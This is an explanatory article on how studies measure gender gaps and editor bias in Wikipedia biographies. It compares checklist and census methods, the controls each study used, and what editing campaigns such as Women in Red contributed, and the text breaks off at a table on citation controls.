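# How gender bias in Wikipedia biographies is measured, and why studies disagree

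## What counts as a gender gap in Wikipedia biographies, and what counts as bias

About one in five biographies in the English Wikipedia is about a woman. Since 2011, researchers have tried to work out how much of that imbalance comes from Wikipedia itself. They have also compared existing biographies of men and women by their length, the articles that link to them, and the words editors chose. Their answers often conflict, but the conflict looks worse than it is because researchers use terms loosely.

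A gap is any measured difference between women's and men's biographies, whatever its cause. Editor bias is the part of a gap that arises because editors treat comparable women and men differently. Many papers use "bias" for both. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines "content bias" as any systemic difference in the text of articles about different groups. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (Wagner, Garcia and colleagues, 2015) uses "coverage bias" for a difference in how many notable women and men have articles. Neither definition includes a cause, so a paper with "bias" in its title may describe only a gap.

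### How a biography comes to exist

Anyone with a web connection can start a Wikipedia article, even one about themselves. No editorial board commissions biographies, so a person has one only if a volunteer chose to write it and it hasn't been deleted. New writers often submit a draft, which another editor accepts or declines. Any editor can nominate a published article for deletion, and editors then discuss whether to keep it.

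Editors apply the same test, notability, at both points. In ordinary speech the word means something like fame, and researchers often use it that way. On Wikipedia it mostly means that independent, reliable publications have covered the person in depth. Notabilias' *Who gets written about?* (2026), an article by a firm that sells notability assessments, points out that the guideline contains no test of gender, or of anything else about the person. Another policy forbids "original research", so an editor who knows first-hand that a chemist did important work still needs a published source for it.

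In a much-cited case, editors repeatedly rejected drafts of a biography of the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland before she won the Nobel Prize in 2018, according to *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* (2026). One editor's stated reason was that the draft's references did not show that she qualified for an article. The two men who shared the prize with her already had articles.

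Each language has its own Wikipedia, with its own editors and articles, so a person can have a biography in German and none in English. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) describes hundreds of more or less separate communities. *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, 2026) found that the 35 non-English editions it covered cite 2.3 million research publications that the English edition does not.

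Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, puts women at roughly 10 to 15% of Wikipedia's volunteer editors. That figure alone is weak evidence of editor bias, although people who suspect bias often start from it. A mostly male group could still apply the notability test evenly.

### The share of biographies about women

The usual starting figure for English Wikipedia is 15.5%, for 2014. It comes from Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer (2015), in *First Women, Second Sex*, who used DBpedia, a structured database extracted from Wikipedia. DBpedia listed 1,445,021 articles about persons. The researchers had a gender for 893,380 of them (61.82%), and the 15.5% is a share of that smaller number. (DBpedia's "persons" also include some fictional characters, 4,023 of those with a known gender, which is too few to matter.)

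For later years, the best series comes from Women in Red, a WikiProject whose volunteers write missing biographies of women. Women's share of biographies was 15.84% in September 2015, 17.37% at the start of 2018 and 19.11% in January 2022. It rose from 19.72% on 1 January 2024 to 20.01% at the end of December, so it was about 20% in June 2024. In the newest count, from 20 June 2026, it was 20.38% (435,186 of 2,135,812 biographies).

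Women's overall share of biographies rises slowly partly because each year's new biographies are few compared with the existing ones. In 2025 English Wikipedia gained 64,114 biographies, and 28% of them were about women. Added to two million existing biographies, they raised the overall share by about a quarter of a percentage point. If women's share of new biographies stayed at 28%, the overall share could never pass 28%.

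Some of the apparent growth early in the series came from older articles that the counting tool had previously missed. The tool found fewer biographies in 2015 than DBpedia had listed in 2014, and its count caught up only in 2017.

The share of women also differs between editions. Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016), in *Women Through the Glass Ceiling*, compared the 20 largest editions in 2014 and found the lowest share of women in the German edition (13.2%) and the highest in the Korean (22.6%). A figure is therefore hard to use if its edition isn't given, as with the 19% that *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* attributes to the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation that runs Wikipedia.

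### How researchers assign gender

Wikipedia articles carry no reliable field for gender, so somebody has to infer it, and the studies do this in two ways.

One way to label the gender of a biography's subject is to count pronouns. If an article has many more instances of "she" and "her" than of "he" and "him", the program labels its subject a woman. Graells-Garrido and colleagues took their labels from Bamman and Smith, who had checked the method on 500 random biographies. Every label it assigned was correct, and it assigned 97.6% of those it should have. But 38% of the persons in DBpedia had no label, presumably because the researchers joined two datasets that did not cover the same articles. This could have distorted the 15.5% figure if the share of women among the unlabelled biographies was unusually high or low. The distortion was probably small, since the project's September 2015 count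 covered some 400,000 more biographies and came to 15.84%.

The other way is to look the person up in Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, with an entry for each subject. Women in Red calculates its percentages from Wikidata. Writing an article doesn't automatically create an entry. People add entries by hand or with bots, according to the project's page *WikiProject Women in Red/Metrics/Wikidata*, and an accurate percentage needs entries for all the men as well as all the women. If volunteers added women's entries sooner than men's, the percentage of women would rise even if nobody wrote a new article.

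Pronoun counts also sort everyone into male or female. Wikidata records more genders, but Wagner and colleagues (2016) excluded the others because they were so few. Field and colleagues kept five, with cisgender men (men whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth) as the comparison group. They could match 64,828 biographies of cisgender women with similar biographies of cisgender men, but only 134 of transgender women, 127 of non-binary people and 53 of transgender men. They stress that they record gender as Wikipedia's editors and readers perceive it, at one date. These limits barely affect the overall share of women, but a few dozen wrong entries could change a result for the smaller groups.

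### Where a gap can come from

Field and colleagues name three possible sources. Society may give women fewer chances to do the things that make a person notable. The publications that editors rely on may give women less coverage, or different coverage, than men who did the same things. Editors themselves may treat women and men unequally. Strickland's case could involve all of these, though the rejection alone doesn't show which. Physics has few women at the top, journalists may have written less about her than about her co-winners, and the editor who declined the draft may have held it to a higher standard than a draft about a man.

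Press coverage can favour men even in fields where women are the majority. Women make up 75% of Australia's health workforce, yet Kathryn Shine and two colleagues found that men were over-represented as sources in Australian health journalism, as Hochstrasser (2026) reports in *The media still quote men more often than women*. Coverage can also arrive decades late. According to Notabilias, no national newspaper in the 1960s profiled the Black women mathematicians who were computing spaceflight trajectories for NASA, and the sources needed for a Wikipedia article appeared only after Margot Lee Shetterly's 2016 book.

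A hypothetical example shows why the sources of a gap are hard to separate. A profession has 700 men and 300 women. Journalists profile 20% of the men and 10% of the women, or 140 men and 30 women. Wikipedia's editors then write biographies of half of each profiled group, or 70 men and 15 women. Women are now 18% of the biographies but 30% of the profession. A researcher who checks every member of the profession will find that men are twice as likely as women to have an article, even though the editors treated profiled men and women alike. If the editors had been biased and written up only 12 of the 30 women, the share would be 15%. A researcher who saw only the final share could not tell whether the editors were biased.

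Most studies measure the combined effect of unequal opportunity, unequal coverage and unequal editing, or of whichever parts their design has failed to remove. Wagner and colleagues (2016) say that they can measure their main effect but cannot establish its origin. Bayer and Czarking0 (2026), in *Women in blue?*, a review in the newsletter that covers research on Wikipedia, likewise warn that a coverage gap need not come from editors "putting the thumb on the scale". Volunteers who set out to write about women also treat comparable people differently, in women's favour.

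Two kinds of comparison partly address this problem. The first compares Wikipedia with other reference works, whose writers faced the same society and much the same publications. Martel and Villeneuve (2026), in *Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques*, do this across dozens of biographical resources to ask whether the gap is specific to Wikipedia or common to encyclopedias. The second, suggested by Field and colleagues, compares language editions of Wikipedia. If two people's articles are equally long in English but one is much shorter in Spanish, the people's lives cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both languages. Field and colleagues conclude that more editing could close the gap. They seem right to rule out the lives as a cause, but editors in different languages draw on partly different publications, so unequal sources remain a possible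 explanation.

### What researchers measure

Coverage is easily confused with the headline figure, which is the share of existing biographies that are about women. Coverage is the proportion of notable women who have an article, compared with the same proportion for men. Suppose an outside list has 1,000 notable men and 100 notable women, and Wikipedia has articles on 900 of the men and 90 of the women. Women are about 9% of those biographies, but coverage is equal, at 90% for both. Reagle, in *The Nuance of the Gendergap Statistics*, describes how easily readers misunderstood a finding about proportions of missing articles, even after he had worked on the sentence for a while. Coverage is also hard to measure because, as Wagner and colleagues (2015) concede, nobody has a list of notable people that is both unbiased and independent of Wikipedia.

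Researchers measure an article's length in words or characters. They also treat the biographies as a network, recording whether articles about women link to men more often than articles about men link to women, and how central each group is. To compare wording, they identify terms that appear disproportionately in one gender's biographies and sort them into themes such as family or sport. Wagner and colleagues (2015) also count who appears on the front page. Other researchers look at how many language editions cover a person, or how often editors have revised the article. Tripodi (2021), in *Ms. Categorized*, used nominations for deletion, along with interviews and observation of editors.

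These measures need not agree. A group can have full coverage and short articles, or long articles that few others link to.

### Confounders, and what each study held constant

A confounder is a trait that differs between the women and men compared and also affects the measure. Sport is the clearest example. Words such as "footballer" and "league" are among the most typical of men's biographies because more male footballers have articles. As Field and colleagues note, editors do not leave out women's football achievements. Sport also affects women's overall share of biographies. Andrew Gray's 2023 counts, reproduced by Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, show that women make up 24.5% of living people born in the 1990s who have an English biography, or 50.5% when athletes are excluded.

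To control for a confounder, a researcher either compares people who share the trait or estimates its effect statistically and subtracts it. The main studies differ widely in what they controlled. In the oldest, *Gender Bias in Wikipedia and Britannica*, Reagle and Rhue (2011) checked names from six sources against both encyclopedias. The two newest start with professors, whether or not they have a Wikipedia article. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar (2026) studied biologists in the United States, and Spagert, İnal and Wolf (2026) studied professors in Germany. Bayer and Czarking0 review both studies.

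| Study | Year of data | People compared | What was controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagle and Rhue | by 2011 | Thousands of names from six sources | Presence on the same list; Britannica as yardstick |
| Wagner and colleagues (2015) | 2014 | People on three lists of notable figures, six language editions | Presence on the same list |
| Graells-Garrido and colleagues | 2014 | 893,380 English biographies | Little; some figures given by occupation |
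| Wagner and colleagues (2016) | 2014 | 590,741 English biographies with a usable birth date | Profession, birth decade |
| Tripodi | from 2017 | English biographies nominated for deletion | Notability, judged by whether the article survived |
| Field and colleagues | 2020 | Living people with English biographies, very short articles excluded | Traits in Wikipedia's category tags, by pairing similar people |
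| Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar | 2014–2024 | 2,104 women and 3,721 men, biology professors at leading US research universities | Same profession; for length, views and edits also rank, seniority and research output |
| Spagert and colleagues | by 2026 | 1,839 professors in Germany, German edition | Discipline, university type, publications, awards, press articles, networking |

Spagert and colleagues come closest to holding press coverage constant, because their survey data include each professor's press articles. Both Field and colleagues and Wagner and colleagues (2016) control for traits like occupation, which removes the effect of footballers on the gap, but two people with the same occupation can still have very different amounts of press coverage. The gaps those studies report therefore include any effect of that difference.

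## Checking Wikipedia against lists of notable people

To measure coverage, a researcher needs to find people who might deserve a Wikipedia article but don't have one. The usual solution is a reference list, which is a list of notable people from a source outside Wikipedia. The researcher looks up every name in Wikipedia and compares the percentages of listed women and men who have no article. Martel and Villeneuve call this the checklist method in *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources*.

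Looking up names also avoids the question of what share of biographies should be about women, on which reference works differ. Reagle and Rhue found that women were 28.7% of the people born after 1909 in Gale's large biographical database, but 24.5% of those in *Current Biography Illustrated* and 15% of those in American National Biography Online. Women were 16% of their sample of Wikipedia biographies, which is well below Gale's share but close to American National Biography's.

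### Six lists and two encyclopedias

In June 2010 Reagle and Rhue looked up 20,969 names in English Wikipedia and in the online *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Almost nine in ten names came from *Chambers Biographical Dictionary*. The rest came from *TIME* magazine's most influential people of 2008, *The Atlantic*'s 100 most influential figures in American history, the women profiled by the National Women's History Project, 1,000 random names from *American National Biography*, and 1,000 random names from Wikipedia's own biographies as of 2007.

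A program searched each encyclopedia through Google and compared the titles of the top four results with the person's name, allowing for differences in spelling and word order. If the article was under a different name and the program did not recognise it, the person was counted as missing. This error probably affects women more than men, because some women appear under a maiden name in one work and a married name in another.

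Britannica served as a comparison. If Wikipedia left out women more than Britannica did, history alone could not explain the difference. The table shows the percentage of women and men on each list who had no article.

| List | Women missing from Wikipedia | Men missing from Wikipedia | Women missing from Britannica | Men missing from Britannica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chambers | 11% | 5% | 44% | 29% |
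| American National Biography | 31% | 17% | 63% | 69% |
| *TIME* | 0% | 1% | 42% | 36% |
| *The Atlantic* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Wikipedia's own list | 1% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| National Women's History Project | 26% | no men | 56% | no men |
| All six | 13% | 5% | 49% | 33% |
| All except the women's history list (recalculated) | 11% | 5% | 48% | 33% |

Wikipedia was far more complete than Britannica, but a woman on these lists was still more than twice as likely as a man to have no Wikipedia article. Comparing women's share of a list with their share of the people on it who had articles would have hidden this, because Wikipedia lacked so few people of either gender. In Chambers, women were 12.5% of the people whose gender the program could determine, and 11.8% of those who also had a Wikipedia article.

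Since the lists differ so much, Reagle and Rhue also fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each trait changes the odds of having an article. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. They used 2,205 people from *TIME*, *The Atlantic*, American National Biography and a random sample of Chambers, and entered each person twice, once for each encyclopedia.

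The coefficient "Male" measures men's advantage in Britannica, and at 0.16 it was too small to distinguish from zero. The coefficient "Male in Wikipedia" measures how much bigger men's advantage is in Wikipedia than in Britannica. It was 0.55, and chance alone would produce a value that far from zero less than 1% of the time. The coefficients are logarithms, so the full effect in Wikipedia is *e* raised to their sum (0.71), or 2.04, which means a man had about twice a woman's odds of having a Wikipedia article. For people in American National Biography, the model predicts that Wikipedia covers 70% of women and 83% of men, almost exactly what Reagle and Rhue observed.

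The model does worse for Britannica on the same list, predicting coverage of 30% for women and 33% for men when the actual figures were 37% and 31%. It has only one "Male" effect per encyclopedia, so it can't describe an encyclopedia that covers men better on one list and women better on another.

### Rechecking the 2010 figures

The 13% figure is slightly too high because it includes the National Women's History Project, a list with no men. Women on that list who have no Wikipedia article raise the women's rate, while the list has no effect on the men's rate. Without it, 298 of 2,614 women (11.4%) had no article, compared with 965 of 17,594 men (5.5%). The gap is a little smaller, but women are still about twice as likely as men to have no article.

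Reagle and Rhue also write that women had 2.6 times greater "odds" of omission than men in Wikipedia and 1.48 times greater odds in Britannica. They got these numbers by dividing the percentage of women missing by the percentage of men missing (13 by 5 for Wikipedia, 49 by 33 for Britannica), so they are ratios of rates, not of odds. The two kinds of ratio are nearly equal when few people are missing, but Britannica lacked a third of the men and half of the women. Without the all-women list, the odds ratios are 2.2 for Wikipedia and 1.8 for Britannica. In percentage points, Britannica's gap is larger, at about 15 points against Wikipedia's 6.

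The evidence that Wikipedia has a larger gender gap than Britannica is weaker than the evidence that Wikipedia has a gap at all. Much of the contrast comes from American National Biography, where Britannica covered women better than men. On Chambers alone, the odds ratios are 2.2 and 1.9. However, when Reagle and Rhue reran the Chambers regression with controls for the period in which people lived, the gap remained in Wikipedia and Britannica had none. Britannica is also a low standard, since women were 11% of its biographies in June 2024 and 19.8% of English Wikipedia's, by Martel and Villeneuve's count.

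The program also often failed to identify the gender of people who were in neither encyclopedia. It worked out gender mainly by counting pronouns in the articles, so for these people it had to use titles such as "Countess" and first names. On the all-women list, 77 women had no Wikipedia article, but the program recognised only 66 of them as women. In Chambers, it assigned no gender to 404 of the 1,475 people missing from Wikipedia.

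This could not have produced a false gap, because even if all 404 were men, Wikipedia would lack 7.6% of the men in Chambers and 10.9% of the women. If they were all women, the women's figure would rise to 24%. Reagle and Rhue checked their regression the same way, counting everyone of unknown gender first as male and then as female, and got similar results.

### The opposite result in 2014

Wagner and colleagues (2015) used the same method in November 2014 and found no disadvantage for women. They checked three lists against six language editions (English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Russian). Most editions covered a slightly higher proportion of the listed women than of the listed men, but the differences were not statistically significant.

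They present this as confirming Reagle and Rhue, who, they write, found no gender difference in coverage. That is a misreading, since Reagle and Rhue concluded that there was "evidence of gender bias in Wikipedia coverage of biographies". (On article length the two studies do agree that women have no consistent disadvantage.)

The two sets of data are four years apart, and Wikipedia may have improved in that time. The lists also differ in ways that make a gap hard to find.

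One of the three is Pantheon, a dataset of 11,341 globally famous people. Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2015) describe how they built it in *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*. They started with 2,394,169 people in Freebase, an openly edited database, kept the 997,276 who had a Wikipedia article, and then kept only those with articles in more than 25 language editions. Everyone in Pantheon therefore had an English article before Wagner and colleagues looked for one, so English coverage had to be about 100% for both genders, regardless of how well editors had covered less famous women.

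The 25-edition rule also removes the people for whom an editor's judgement matters most. Yu and colleagues give the example of Heather Fargo, a former mayor of Sacramento, who is locally famous but doesn't meet the rule. If editors are harsher on women, it would show among people like her, not among people like Nefertiti, who is on the list. According to Krivaa and Coscia (2024), in *Traces of Unequal Entry Requirement for Illustrious People on Wikipedia*, a later version of Pantheon has 88,937 people but still includes only those with pages in several languages. They used it to study links between biographies, not coverage.

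Freebase supplied the largest list, about 120,000 people with known dates and places of birth and death. Freebase took part of its data from Wikipedia, so some people were probably on the list because they had an article. Wagner and colleagues also picked their six editions because those editions covered this list best, which limited how much coverage of men and women could differ.

The remaining list comes from *Human Accomplishment*, a 2003 book by Charles Murray. It has 4,002 people who contributed to the arts or sciences before 1950. Only 88 are women, so one missing woman changes women's coverage by more than a percentage point. Murray relied on encyclopedias and similar sources rather than Wikipedia, and a woman probably had to be very prominent to appear in enough of them to make the list.

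Wagner and colleagues recognise that a list like this can mislead. Suppose Wikipedia has articles on everyone who is very famous, on half of the moderately famous men and on a quarter of the moderately famous women. A list contains 100 very famous women, 100 very famous men and 100 moderately famous men. Wikipedia covers all of the women on the list but only 75% of the men, even though a moderately famous woman is half as likely as a moderately famous man to have an article.

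Such a check can also overstate Wikipedia's bias. If a biographical dictionary's editors had made a special effort to include overlooked women, the check would show a gap even if Wikipedia's editors were even-handed. Reagle and Rhue's design doesn't rule this out for Chambers or American National Biography.

Wagner and colleagues hoped to get around the problem by using three lists that barely overlap, assuming that each would have a different bias. Their overlap figures support this assumption less than they seem to. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of people on both by the number on at least one. The result for Freebase and *Human Accomplishment* was only 0.016, but it could not have exceeded about 0.04 because the Freebase list is so much longer. Given the lists' sizes, 0.016 means that about 1,800 of the 4,002 people in *Human Accomplishment*, nearly half, were also on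 the Freebase list. Even lists with no names in common could share a bias if every compiler required women to be more famous than men to be included.

Wagner and colleagues found that Wikipedia covered the women and men on the lists they used about equally well, but they accept that they cannot make absolute statements about coverage.

### Lists made without Wikipedia

In *Gender Asymmetries in the depiction of Historical Figures*, Wang, Wagner and Bazzan (2023) used a list independent of Wikipedia, the 594 people who appear in the *Ecclesiastical History of the English People*, which the monk Bede wrote in the eighth century. After controlling for occupation, they found that women were less likely than men to have a Wikipedia page, but that women with pages had them in more language editions. The researchers take this as a sign that women may face stricter criteria.

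This comparison avoids the circularity, but Bede had biases too. Among the people with no Wikidata entry, women are more likely than men to be unnamed. Bede's book mentions a "Wife of Sebbi", for example, while an unnamed man is more likely to be described as something like an "Aged priest". An editor couldn't write much of a biography of the wife of Sebbi, so part of the gap may come from Bede rather than Wikipedia.

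Lists of award winners are a more modern alternative. Zhang and Terveen (2021), in *Quantifying the Gap*, listed the people who had won awards since 1980 from American professional societies in chemistry, psychology, sociology, computer science and economics. They found no significant difference between the proportions of women and men with a Wikidata entry, and the women's proportion was higher in four of the five fields. However, equal coverage in Wikidata doesn't establish equal coverage in Wikipedia, because bots add many of Wikidata's entries and an entry can be a few lines of data.

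Their study still shows how much the comparison group matters. Women's share of the Wikidata entries in these fields was about the same as their share of the awards, and both were well below their share of the people working in the fields. The entries look fair compared with the award lists but not with the workforce, and a researcher who thinks the societies overlook women will not accept the awards as the standard.

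Patel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Gender Completeness in Wikipedia*, tried to do without a list. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist tags some lions, releases them, and later catches some more. If most of the second catch already have tags, there are probably few lions left to find. Patel and colleagues treated an edit to a biography in a given week as a catch, and used five years of edits to estimate how many biographies each occupation should have.

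By these estimates, men's biographies were more complete in 16 occupations and women's in 13. The estimates are fragile, though. One formula put Wikipedia's coverage of women engineers at 78% and another at 100%, because the calculation rests on just 25 women. A more basic problem is that nobody can edit an article that doesn't exist, so a woman without one can never appear in a sample. The method therefore seems better suited to counting existing articles than to finding missing ones. Patel and colleagues note that they had no true figures to check their estimates against.

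### When editors work from the list

A list compiled independently of Wikipedia can still influence it once editors read the list. Ford, Pietsch and Tall (2021), in *What’s Wikipedia’s role in deciding who gets honoured?*, compared English Wikipedia with the Order of Australia, a national honour. Page creation jumped each January and June, when the government announced new awards. Women honoured for politics, the military, the media, academia or law tended to have a page before the award, while those honoured for nursing, aged care or disability support tended to get one afterwards. Some women in the caring professions never got a page, according to *Gender and the invisibility of care on Wikipedia* (2023).

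Measured coverage also depends on how far down a list goes. In the Australian figures, 85% of people with the highest regular award had a page, compared with 4% of those with the lowest. Women receive fewer of the higher awards, so combining all ranks could show lower coverage for women even if they were as likely as men to have a page at every rank.

Wikipedia editors reacted to Reagle and Rhue's study while it was under way. In September 2009, Reagle and Rhue posted early results for 174 women from the National Women's History Project. Wikipedia lacked biographies of 23 of them, and Britannica lacked 74. Within a day, members of a feminism task force on Wikipedia began writing the missing biographies, and by November they had at least started 6 of the 23. Reagle and Rhue call the data from this list "tainted" and left it out of their regression, but it is still in the pooled 13%.

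Wagner and colleagues suggest that work of this kind may be one reason women had slightly higher coverage than men in 2014. If so, high coverage of women on well-known lists is a poor guide to how editors treat women who are on no list.

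## Counting every professor, with and without an article

Another way to find people who lack an article is to list everyone who holds a certain kind of post, such as every biology professor at a set of universities, and look up each of them in Wikipedia. The list includes people nobody has picked out as notable, so a compiler's opinion of women doesn't affect who is on it. Adams et al. (2019), in *Who Counts as a Notable Sociologist on Wikipedia?*, call such a group an "at-risk population". Everyone in it could in principle get an article, so a researcher can estimate each person's chance of having one.

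Professors suit this design because Wikipedia has a separate notability guideline for academics, sometimes called the professor test. Its criteria include significant impact on the field, major prizes and membership of selective scholarly societies. As Venus (2024) points out in *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia*, these are easier to measure than what makes an artist or a politician notable.

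A census result for sociologists may not hold for biologists, let alone for actors. A census also counts only people who were hired, so it misses any qualified women whom universities turned away. Even within a field the roll can miss many people who have articles. Of the 452 living people whom Wikipedia listed as American sociologists in August 2014, only 53% were on the roll that Adams et al. compiled. Most of the others worked at smaller colleges, had left academia or the country, or were not sociologists in the academic sense.

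### Fields where women had fewer articles

Adams et al. identified 2,978 people, 43% of them women, from the autumn 2014 staff pages of 96 sociology departments at leading American research universities. They coded each person's gender, rank and year of doctorate by hand, and computed an h-index from Google Scholar. (An h-index of 10 means that ten of the person's publications have at least ten citations each.) In October 2016, 16% of the men and 7% of the women had a Wikipedia article.

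They also give figures by race, which are generally higher: 24% of white men, 11% of white women, 13% of minority men and 10% of minority women. These cannot average out to 16% and 7%, so the two sets must be percentages of different groups. In either set, men are about twice as likely as women to have an article.

Some of this gap comes from seniority. Among the women, 45% had earned their doctorates since 2000, compared with 24% of the men, and the average h-index was 14.4 for women and 20.5 for men. After Adams et al. controlled for rank, year of doctorate, h-index, race and whether the department was in the top 20 in a logistic regression, women's odds of having an article were 0.75 times men's. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.99, just below the value of 1 that would mean equal odds.

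Adams et al. conclude that the differences they measured explain only about half of the gap, but their figures suggest somewhat more. Women's odds of having an article were about 0.4 times men's without controls and 0.75 times with them. On the logarithmic scale that the regression uses, that change removes roughly two thirds of the gap.

Venus followed more than 32,000 economists from 2001 to 2019, taking everyone who published in at least one of 36 journals. The sample is based on authorship rather than academic posts, but like a census it includes people with and without Wikipedia articles. Women were 53% less likely than men to have an article in the English edition. The gap fell to 16% when she held constant their publications, citations, editorships, prizes and fellowships, and to 9% when she also held constant the years since their first publication.

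The 9% is an average over nearly two decades, but the gap changed over that time. Women were less likely to have an article than men with similar records until 2016, about as likely in 2017 and 2018, and more likely in 2019. Women in psychology did not catch up in the same way and were still behind in the 2010s. Over the whole period, they were 61% less likely than men to have an article, or 31% less likely with controls.

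Men may write their own articles more often than women do, which could help explain a gap between equally accomplished men and women. Venus could not tell which authors were writing about themselves, so she counted how many pages each had created. Someone who only wants an article about himself has little reason to write a second one. Women's share was about 5 percentage points lower among economists whose articles were written by authors who had created only one page. This evidence is indirect because a one-time author could just as well be a colleague or a fan.

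### Fields where women have more

Among mathematicians, Venus found little difference between women and men before controls. With controls, women were 72% more likely than men to have an article, and all of this advantage came from the 2010s.

The biggest reversal is in biology. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar searched English Wikipedia by hand for every tenured and tenure-track biology professor at 146 American research universities in 2024. They found articles on 197 of the 2,104 women (9.36%) and 278 of the 3,721 men (7.47%), which makes women 25% more likely to have one. Combining the figures by rank in WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have* (2026) with those in Dolan's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (2026) gives the number of people behind each percentage.

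| Rank | Women | Women with an article | Men | Men with an article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 628 | 4 (0.6%) | 710 | 5 (0.7%) |
| Associate professor | 575 | 18 (3.1%) | 918 | 8 (0.9%) |
| Full professor | 901 | 175 (19.4%) | 2,093 | 265 (12.7%) |
| All | 2,104 | 197 (9.4%) | 3,721 | 278 (7.5%) |

Nearly all the articles are about full professors, a rank held by 56% of the men and 43% of the women. The overall figures therefore understate how much more likely women are to have an article than men of the same rank. If the women had the men's mix of ranks but kept their own rate of having an article at each rank, 11.8% of them would have one, and they would be 58% more likely than men to have one.

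Women's lead is also concentrated among the more prominent professors. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar sorted the professors into 13 groups by h-index, and women were significantly ahead in the nine highest. There was no difference in the lowest groups. According to WIA Report, women led at the 100 top-ranked universities but not at the other 46.

Women in this census were significantly less likely than men to have an article until 2018, and the trend reversed in 2022. The figures for past years are less certain because Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar worked backwards from people employed in 2024. As Dolan notes, this leaves out anyone who had retired or left by then. The professors who retired were probably mostly men, and some of them surely had articles, so men's lead in 2014 may have been larger than the census shows. The lead could also be overstated, because many of the assistant professors of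 2024, almost half of whom are women, were still students in 2014. If the 2014 percentages include them, they lower the women's rate more than the men's.

The women with articles had fewer publications and citations and shorter careers than the men with articles. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar infer from this that men now need a stronger record than women to get an article. The women's articles were also longer.

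In Germany, Spagert, İnal and Wolf surveyed 1,839 professors online and checked which of them had an article in the German Wikipedia. Bayer and Czarking0 also call this a census, but it covers only professors who answered the questionnaire. If a high public profile made professors more willing to answer, and did so more for women than for men, the sample would favour women.

In the regression, the coefficient for women was 0.340, which means their odds of having an article were about 1.4 times those of men with the same values on the other variables. For a man with a 20% chance of having an article, the matching woman's chance would be 26%. If gender made no difference, a coefficient at least that far from zero would occur about 2.4% of the time. The difference between women and men came entirely from science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

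Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in date and field. The sociologists' figures are from 2016, when female economists were also behind men with similar records. Female economists reached parity a year or two later, and female biologists had passed it by 2022. The date can't explain everything, because psychology and mathematics, which Venus measured over the same years, ended up on opposite sides of parity. A census of one discipline is weak evidence about another, and Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar warn that their result may not extend beyond biology.

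### What the editing campaigns contributed

Organised editing is the most obvious possible cause of the reversal. Women in Red, which started in July 2015, is named after the red links Wikipedia uses for articles that don't exist yet. Its members list women who have no article and run edit-a-thons, events where people gather to write the missing articles and newcomers learn how.

Of the 197 articles on female biologists, 163 date from 2015 or later. According to Bayer and Czarking0, members of Women in Red created 78 of these (48%). Members of a related project, Women Scientists, created 16, but people in both projects created 14 of those. Students on university courses that involve editing Wikipedia created 13.

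Without the 78 articles, 5.7% of the women would have an article, and women would be 24% less likely than men to have one. The women's lead over the men's rate is only about 40 articles, so Women in Red accounts for all of it if about half of the 78 would not exist without the project. That seems likely, but an author's membership in the project doesn't prove that the project caused the article. Some members would have written about women scientists anyway, and other people would have written some of the articles.

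Venus did a similar calculation for economists. She classed editors as activists if they belonged to Women in Red, Women Scientists or Wikipedia's Gender Gap Task Force, or were students on courses with a clear gender focus. By 2019 these activists had created almost 100 of the roughly 250 articles on women in her sample. When she treated those articles as unwritten, women's remaining disadvantage doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points.

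She then looked at whom the other editors chose. Among professors with equal records, they were significantly more likely to pick men in the 2000s, but from 2011 they picked women and men about equally. This is better evidence on editor bias than any figure for total coverage, because it separates ordinary editors from campaigners. It may slightly understate how often ordinary editors would choose women. If an activist wrote about a woman in 2016, nobody else could write about her in 2017, but the calculation still counts her as a woman the other editors passed over.

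An independent evaluation of two other campaigns suggests a more modest gain in new coverage. *Gender Divide in Wikipedia* (Langrock and González-Bailón, 2022) examined edit-a-thons by Art+Feminism, which covers women and nonbinary artists, and 500 Women Scientists. Of the more than 11,000 biographies it analysed, participants had created or edited about 3,000. The other 8,000 were of male artists and scientists, and of athletes and politicians of both genders, whose professions had no such campaign.

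Ladyzhensky reports in *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* that only 250 of the 3,000 campaign articles were entirely new, so most of the work went into improving existing articles. The campaign articles were longer and drew more readers on average than articles about men or other women, though readers following links were still less likely to reach them. The campaigns may not have caused the higher readership, because volunteers choose whom to write about and may choose women whom people already look up.

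In 2011 the president of the American Sociological Association, Erik Olin Wright, launched a drive to improve sociology on Wikipedia. Adams et al. found little sign that it changed who has an article. White women's share of the sociologists covered rose slowly from 17% in 2005 to 22% in 2016, with no jump after the drive began. By contrast, Krivaa and Coscia, who studied links between biographies, report visible effects of Wikipedia's initiatives and a narrowing gap.

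In October 2026, news coverage reported that the comedian Sandi Toksvig was raising money for Mappa Mundi, a project she is developing with the University of Cambridge. According to *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia's gender gap*, it would be an interactive digital atlas of knowledge that mainstream sources have sidelined or removed. The project is separate from Wikipedia and adds no biographies to it, but it could indirectly help narrow the gender gap there if Wikipedia's editors came to accept it as a source.

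### Whether to control for citations

All these comparisons depend on what a researcher holds constant, and the most contested choice is whether to control for citations. A control can even reverse a result. Suppose a discipline has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the men are more often highly cited.

| | Men | Men with an article | Women | Women with an article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
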